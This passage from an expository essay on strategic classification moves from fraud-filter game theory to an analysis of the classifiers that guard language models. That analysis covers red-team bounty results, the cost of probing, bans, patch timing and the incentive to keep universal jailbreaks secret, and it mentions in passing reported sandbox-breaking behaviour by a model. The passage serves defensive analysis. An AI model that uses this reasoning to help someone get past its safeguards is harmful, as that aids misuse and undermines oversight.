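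Roussillon and Loiseau's algorithm learns the caps Gᵢ on what each type of attacker can expect to gain, and calculates π from them. After each request, the defender finds out whether it was an attack and, if so, of which type. In round t it then adjusts the caps as follows:

- After an attack of type i, it lowers Gᵢ by 1/√t, whatever the attacker sent and whether or not the defender caught him.
- After a legitimate input v that had some chance of being flagged, it raises the cap that determined π(v) by C_fa(v)/(U_u(v) + U_d(v)), multiplied by 1/√t. It does this even if v got through.
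- After a legitimate input that had no chance of being flagged, it leaves the caps alone.

A false alarm costs the bank 2% of the payment, so one attack lowers the cap as much as fifty legitimate payments above the cap raise it. There are 99 legitimate payments for every attack. When the cap is below $100, all 99 exceed it, so the cap tends to rise. When the cap is between $100 and $200, only about 20 exceed it, so the cap tends to fall. The cap therefore settles around the optimum of $100, and the bank never has to estimate how common fraud is or how its customers' payments are distributed.

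The speed depends on the units, because the first step is always one unit. If the bank measures money in hundreds of dollars and starts with its filter switched off (G = $500), the cap takes about 62,000 requests to fall to $100. If it measures in single dollars, the cap takes 10,000 times as many requests.

The regret after T rounds is at most

D²√T/2 + L²(√T − ½).

D is the greatest distance the caps might have to move, and L limits how far a single update can overshoot. Shrinking the steps as 1/√t makes both terms grow with the square root of T, so the average regret per request falls towards zero. If the defender instead learned π(v) separately for every input, D² would be the number of possible inputs. With 30 yes-or-no features, the defender would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ requests before the bound guaranteed an average regret below one unit. The number of caps, by contrast, depends only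 on the number of attacker types.

In simulations with up to 19 features, the regret after 50,000 rounds was below 5,000, while the theorem's upper bound was at least 150,000. The caps came close to their optimal values within 10,000 rounds. Learning was slower with more types of attacker, but not with more features.

The algorithm needs accurate feedback on every request, which a bank may not have. Customers can take weeks to report fraud, and the bank may never find out whether a payment it blocked was genuine.

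Roussillon and Loiseau prove their bound for attackers who always respond optimally, but their proof implies some protection against other attackers. An attacker who sends any other input expects at most Gᵢ, and the cap moves by the same amount as if he had responded optimally. He therefore can't mislead the algorithm through his choice of input. He can still stay away, let honest payments push the cap up, and then come back. But the bank has fewer false alarms in the meantime, and its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed cap by at most the same bound.

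*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) gives attackers more information. In each round, the defender draws a classifier at random and reveals it before the agent responds. An adversary chooses which agent arrives, knowing the distribution but not which classifier was drawn. Afterwards the defender sees the agent's true label and altered features, but never the original features. Randomizing is less useful to a bank that must reveal its classifier this way, since a fraudster in the three-payment example gains an extra $110 on average from knowing which one was drawn.

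### Learning what attackers want

Roussillon and Loiseau's defender knows what each input is worth to each type of attacker. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) studies a defender that has to learn this from the attacker's choices. In its security games, a target corresponds to an input, and the probability of covering it to π(v). The defender commits to a set of coverage probabilities, sees which target the attacker chooses, and tries another set.

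In one of their examples, a single guard can protect one of two targets. When unprotected, the first target is worth 0.5 to the attacker and the second is worth 1. The best strategy covers them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, which makes each worth 1/3 to him. A defender that doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can find this strategy by binary search. It starts by covering both targets equally, sees him attack the second, and shifts coverage towards the second until he switches. After ten trials, the defender has located the switching point to within 0.1 percentage points.

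With more targets, the defender has to search in many dimensions. Blum and colleagues use the fact that, for each target, the coverage probabilities that lead to an attack on it form a convex set. The defender can search each set for the best strategy in it by checking whether the attacker still chooses that target. If the attacker chooses a new target, the defender has found another set to search.

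For n targets, the algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to n^6.5 × (log(n/εδ) + L) to come within ε of the optimum with probability 1 − δ. Here L measures how precisely the payoffs are specified. With ten targets, n^6.5 alone is about three million. In earlier work, the number of trials grew with the number of possible guard deployments, which can be exponential in the number of targets.

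The result assumes that if any coverage leads to an attack on a target, a small range of similar coverages does too. Otherwise, the only strategy that draws the attacker to a harmless target might be one exact combination of probabilities, which the defender would almost certainly never find.

*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) extends the problem to attackers of several unknown types. It distinguishes between a defender that learns the attacker's type after each round and one that sees only what the attacker did. A bank usually sees only the action, because a fraudulent payment rarely reveals who sent it or what else the sender would have tried.

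### Attackers who mislead the defender

Blum and colleagues accept that learning by trial and error may be questionable against terrorists, but consider it perfectly reasonable for routine operations against smugglers. But a smuggler who comes back every week has a reason to mislead the defender.

In the example with two targets, suppose the attacker always attacks the first one during the ten trials. The defender concludes that he cares only about that target and ends up covering it almost all the time. He gains about 0.5 during the trials, compared with 3.6 if he had responded honestly. But after the trials he can attack the second target and gain almost 1 each time instead of 1/3. If the defender sticks to what it has learned, the attacker is ahead by the fifteenth round. Even if he values each round at only 90% of the one before, lying gains him about 10% more than honesty.

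The delay that Haghtalab and colleagues propose removes most of the incentive to lie. If the defender waits 51 rounds before using what it has seen, an attacker with a discount factor of 0.9 lies only when the two targets' values to him differ by at most 0.05. This happens when the second target's coverage is within about three percentage points of 2/3. The defender's final answer can be off by that much, but the attacker gains at most about 0.37 per round.

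The defender therefore needs a search method that tolerates small errors, and it has to learn more slowly. If it kept each trial in place for 51 rounds, ten trials would take 510 rounds. To reduce the losses from these trials, Haghtalab and colleagues have the defender experiment in only one round per batch and use the best strategy found so far while it waits.

They also found a much faster search for security games. The defender's best strategy, once it removes any wasted coverage, also minimizes the attacker's best payoff. So if the attacker chooses a target, the best strategy must cover that target at least as heavily as the strategy being tried, to within a small error. The defender tries the centre of the range of strategies still possible, and each attacker response either cuts away a fixed share of that range or settles the coverage of one target. The number of trials grows roughly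 in proportion to n, compared with n³ for the best previous method. Against patient attackers, the regret grows roughly as n(log T + 1/(1 − γ)), where γ is the attacker's discount factor, so the regret added by patience doesn't grow with T.

Regret increases more in strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better result. The defender runs many copies of a learning algorithm in turn, each on only a fraction of the rounds, which multiplies the regret by about (1/(1 − γ))^(1/4). Since average regret in this problem falls only with the fourth root of T, reaching the same accuracy takes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many rounds, or ten times as many for γ = 0.9 and a hundred times as many for γ = 0.99.

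A defender rarely knows how patient its attackers are. For security games and pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues address this by running several searches with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. When the searches disagree, the defender trusts the slower ones, which are harder to manipulate. The method still assumes that the attacker discounts the future, and a criminal group willing to wait for years would require a very long delay.

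### Which side adapts faster

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) argues that the order of moves depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the best way past it, so the filter leads and the spammers follow. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the filter adjusts to each new message long before the spammers change it again. Sensible spammers then choose the message that will do best after the filter has adjusted, so the spammers lead.

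As a real example of users leading, they describe ride-sharing drivers who sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that if one side adapts slowly enough relative to the other and both learn sensibly, they approach the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. A defender that can choose how fast it adapts can therefore choose which equilibrium to aim for.

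Both sides can do better when the decision-maker follows. In one of their models, a decision-maker predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their features by up to B to get a higher prediction. Suppose B = 2 and the true effect of the features has size 1. If the decision-maker leads, people shift by the full 2, which raises their predictions by 0.4 and adds 0.4 to the decision-maker's loss beyond unavoidable noise. If people lead, they shift by only 1, because the decision-maker would respond to a larger shift by giving the features so little weight that predictions would rise less. Their predictions then rise by 0.5, and the decision-maker's added loss falls to 0.25. In a similar model with logistic regression, neither side ever does worse when people lead.

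Suppose the bank in the example retrains its filter each night, adopting the rule that would have lost it the least against that day's attacks. The next table compares the bank's average loss per request under this policy with its loss if it keeps the min-max mixture. The figures don't account for the time fraudsters take to adjust within a day.

| When fraudsters adapt | Retrain daily on the latest attacks | Keep the min-max mixture |
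|---|---|---|
| Hourly | $4.04 | $1.69 |
| Monthly, responding to the current filter | $0.66 | $1.69 |
| Monthly, anticipating the retraining | $1.69 | $1.69 |

The bank changes its rule once a day, so it is always behind fraudsters who adapt hourly. When it flags $500 payments, they send $200, and when it switches to flagging $200 payments, they go back to $500. The bank loses almost as much as the $5.00 it would lose without any filter. Because it has to move first, it should choose each day's rule by working out how fraudsters will respond, as in the one-shot model.

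Daily retraining works very well against fraudsters who adapt monthly and don't think ahead, because the bank loses a lot only on the first day of each month. But fraudsters who anticipate the retraining can send $100, $200 and $500 in proportions of about 60:30:10, so that flagging any of these amounts costs the bank at least as much as it saves. The retrained filter then flags nothing, and the fraudsters gain $169 per attack on average instead of $100. The bank's total loss is the same $1.69 as under the min-max mixture, but all of it now goes to the fraudsters.

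Zrnic and colleagues prove that a fixed number of updates by the faster side can be enough for a slow defender if attackers improve steadily and continue from where they left off after each change. Their theorems don't establish whether 24 or 30 updates are enough. When the two sides adapt at about the same speed, neither clearly leads, and they may never settle. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, for example, the spammer kept adding and dropping the same words.

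They also assume that attackers adapt at a fixed speed, which the defender can measure and outpace. But a spammer who is losing to a fast filter can automate his own changes, and then perhaps neither side stays faster for long.

Zrnic and colleagues agree with Haghtalab and colleagues that a defender that reacts quickly lets attackers steer it. Haghtalab and colleagues advise reacting slowly because they aim to match what the defender would get by leading, while Zrnic and colleagues show that it sometimes gets more by following. A defender should therefore work out which role gives it better results before deciding how often to retrain.

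A side that looks ahead can also exploit an opponent that learns from past results. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites earlier work on "mean-based" learners, which mostly choose the action that has worked best on average so far. In some games, a planner facing such a learner can gain more per round on average than by committing to a single strategy. The planner can't do this against a learner with no swap regret, which could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another.

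The bank is fairly safe from this kind of exploitation because its game is close to zero-sum. If its ordinary regret per request shrinks to zero, its average loss can't stay above $1.69 at a 1% attack rate, and fraudsters can't take more than the bank loses.

The attackers may be the learners instead. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) warns that the usual results about opponents who learn don't carry over directly to classification, because each person can reach a different set of inputs and the total number of inputs may be infinite. If the attackers are mean-based learners under one natural definition, the defender could keep making mistakes forever even if a perfect rule exists.

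### Retraining on simulated attacks

A defender can also do part of the adapting before it deploys a filter. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, propose a method called RAD, which works with any learning algorithm:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious example, simulate how an attacker would alter it to get past the classifier.
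3. Add the altered examples to the training data, labelled as malicious, and retrain.
4. Repeat until the simulation produces nothing new.

When the process stops, the training data include the attacker's best response to the final classifier for every malicious example. The final training loss therefore includes all of these attacks, so the classifier's loss under attack on the same data can't exceed it.

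If the bank used RAD after seeing only $500 frauds, it would first flag $500 payments. The simulation would then add $200 frauds, and the bank would flag $200 payments too. The simulation would next add $100 frauds, but flagging $100 payments costs more than it saves, so the process would stop. The bank would end up with its best fixed threshold, at a loss of $2.09 per request. RAD avoids the daily cycle between $200 and $500 because it keeps the old attacks when it adds new ones. Li and colleagues note that removing or reweighting the added examples, for instance to restore the original balance of the data, would invalidate the guarantee.

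The guarantee has other limits. It covers only the training data and doesn't ensure that the final training loss will be low. It also depends on the simulated attacker. Finding the best way past a classifier is NP-hard in many attack models, so the simulation usually has to approximate, and a real attacker may find a better way through. For one broad class of attacks, Li and colleagues restart the search from many random points, which gives a version of the guarantee that holds with high probability. And since the result is a single fixed classifier, the bank misses out on the 40 cents per request it could save by randomizing.

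In tests on the Enron emails with 30 features, RAD did almost as well as a method that directly minimizes the loss under attack but can't handle many more than 30. RAD also worked with 2,000 features, usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds, and did not noticeably reduce accuracy when nobody attacked. It remained effective when the defender misjudged the attacker's penalty for each alteration.

Most of these tests used simulated attackers, but one used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. These people were much less successful than the simulated attackers. Li and colleagues then retrained the filter on a model of how the people behaved, and it became considerably better at catching the emails they had written. Ten emails are too few to show how well this would work against professional spammers, who have more practice and more to gain.

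## Do classifiers that guard language models fit the model?

Language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT can help with almost any technical question, including some about making chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks. Developers train the models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an answer anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also run classifiers that check users' prompts and the models' answers. Here an input v is a prompt, a false alarm is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, and the attacker's reward is a useful answer.

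### What the classifiers read and when they stop an answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which had two classifiers. One read the prompt, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold. Anthropic trained both classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

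Attackers later found ways to exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To save computing, they then put a linear probe in front of it. The probe calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already produces while writing, so running it takes almost no extra computing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic on to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide those cases. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage only checks whether the topic is sensitive.

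These classifiers are fixed rules, but a language model usually words its answer differently each time. The system can therefore block a prompt on one try and let it through on the next, so π(v) can lie between 0 and 1 even though the provider never chose to randomize.

When a request to one of Anthropic's newest models is blocked, a weaker model answers it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. This makes false alarms less harmful to honest users. In Roussillon and Loiseau's model, a provider should flag more when false alarms are less harmful.

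### False alarms and computing cost

Anthropic's 2025 prototype classifier would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for practical use. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, while the model's own training alone blocked 14%. This version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested.

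The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation and describes the change in refusals as an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the improvement over the rebuilt version was about a third. The added computation fell further, to 3.5% of what the rebuilt design added.

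The safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models cover more topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that those on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch in June 2026. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with 0.05% of requests. Some of the blocked requests were presumably dangerous, so it isn't a false-alarm rate either.

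Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the classifiers will keep blocking some benign requests, because the company chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. But the 55% figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers still block honest users.

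### What the red-team programmes measured

Red teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic ran its first programme through HackerOne, a company that organizes rewards for reporting security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten dangerous questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per hour, and a determined attacker might value success far more than that.

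Anthropic was mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues found none in this programme, but Anthropic later reported one from a bounty on the first-generation system. The two statements may refer to different programmes.

Cunningham and colleagues report results for four systems, with rewards of up to $35,000. They count an attack as high-risk if it gets answers to at least six of eight questions, with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

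| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but testers attacked it the least, for about 1,736 hours. If it had been as weak as the first design, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. The bounties can also miss weaknesses. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

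### What probing costs

The bounty programmes came close to offline probing. In the later ones, participants didn't pay for their queries and could evidently continue after many refusals. Cunningham and colleagues count only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so the 198,000 attempts on the final system include at least 9,900 refusals.

An ordinary customer would have to pay about $9,500 for 198,000 exchanges with 1,000 tokens each way, and would also put his accounts at risk. This estimate uses the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

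The attacker can't practise on an exact private copy, because the probe that guards the model uses the model's internal calculations, which outsiders can't see. He has to query the live service, where the provider can search its records for patterns, as a stateful defence does.

Anthropic also has Claude assess conversations after it has answered. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, on Fable 5 this caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These flags lead to further investigation but don't block anything, so an attacker keeps his answer even if he is detected, as in Dritsoula and colleagues' model.

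As with Blacklight's rejections, most of these flags will be mistakes if harmful conversations are rare, so someone has to check them before closing accounts.

Cunningham and colleagues don't report how often flags lead to bans. Anthropic's *Security* page summarizes a September 2026 report on eight months of disrupted misuse, but the summary doesn't include the number of accounts closed. Probing a live service carries some risk of a ban, but an outsider can't calculate that risk.

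### Patches, retuning and gaps

Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards with both of its later releases in 2026, on 1 September and 9 November, so no version stayed in place for more than about twelve weeks. The one high-risk attack on Cunningham and colleagues' final system took 30 hours to develop, so an attacker could plausibly find a jailbreak and use it before the next release.

The attacker is worse off if the provider patches the weakness as soon as it learns of it. One fix has public dates. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October 2026 about a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's own refusals and received updated versions a week later (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). This was before release, and the versions with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the week doesn't measure how fast OpenAI patches a classifier in public use. Cunningham and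 colleagues don't report patching times for Anthropic's classifiers either.

An update can make an attacker's knowledge useless. In a test described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers extracted hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Updates don't always help the defender. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

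The chance of detection can also change by accident. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The classifiers' π was therefore zero for every input on that channel. In the 2025 red-team programme, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would reveal neither problem.

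### Reusing and sharing a jailbreak

The assumption that one attack ends the interaction fits worst, because an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak can reuse it or share it.

This matters because a complicated project requires many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker needs detailed help with every step and has a 60% chance of getting it each time. If there are ten independent steps, his chance of getting help with all of them is 0.6%. With three independent tries at each step, it rises to about 52%. But he also has to recognize which answers are good, and they point out that non-experts usually can't. A universal jailbreak would spare him most of this trouble.

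Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attack methods reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other. In Lowd and Meek's terms, the disguised requests are far from the attacker's ideal input. The difference between the two methods suggests that attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

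Sharing a jailbreak makes it useful to more people but also makes the provider more likely to discover it. None of the successful attacks in the 2025 programme used the well-known universal jailbreaks that still worked on unguarded models. An attacker who wants a jailbreak to last therefore has a reason to keep it secret, so providers may not hear about the best ones.

### Bans and identity checks

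If a provider closed each account after ten refusals, the search that produced at least 9,900 refusals in the bounty programme would use up at least 990 accounts. At $5 each, these would add about $5,000 to the attacker's costs, well below the top bounty of $35,000. If the provider checked identities and a convincing fake identity cost $200, the total would rise to $198,000. These prices are invented, but they illustrate that bans deter probing only if new accounts are expensive.

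The provider can't make bans much stricter without losing honest customers. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests a day will be refused about once every 20 days. Closing accounts after a single refusal would soon ban regular users. Even a limit of ten refusals could ban an honest chemist, because the classifiers wrongly flag chemistry questions more often.

Bans do little to stop someone who gets a working jailbreak from a friend. He doesn't need to probe, so he risks his account only when he uses the jailbreak.

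### Restricted access

A provider can also make π depend on who is asking. Anthropic offers approved security professionals looser safeguards at three levels. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at multistage cyber operations under different levels of access:

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
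|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

An attacker may therefore gain more from getting an approved account than from searching for a jailbreak. The checks on applicants are meant to keep attackers from getting one. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, only organizations can apply for Red Team access, and Anthropic and the US government together vet every member of the highest level.

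OpenAI initially limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to selected partners. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, the company also restricts the model's high-risk tools to approved internet addresses. A stolen password alone should therefore not be enough to use them from elsewhere.

Restricting access to a model protects only as long as attackers can't get similar capabilities elsewhere. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI put models with comparable cyber capabilities on general sale two weeks after the restricted release. Much of the protection now depends on the safeguards on these models, which OpenAI describes as its strongest yet.

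### Rapid patching

Patching limits how long a jailbreak stays useful. Suppose finding one costs an attacker $10,000 and using it earns him $500 a day. He breaks even after 20 days. If he expects the provider to patch the jailbreak after a week, he won't start, because he would lose $6,500.

Sharing a jailbreak can get it patched sooner. If ten people each earn $500 a day from it but the provider patches it after five days, they make $25,000 in total. One person who earned the same daily amount and kept it secret for 60 days would make $30,000.

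But a person with fifty questions about one weapon may be able to ask them all in an afternoon. A patch the following week would come too late to stop that person, though it would protect against the next attacker.
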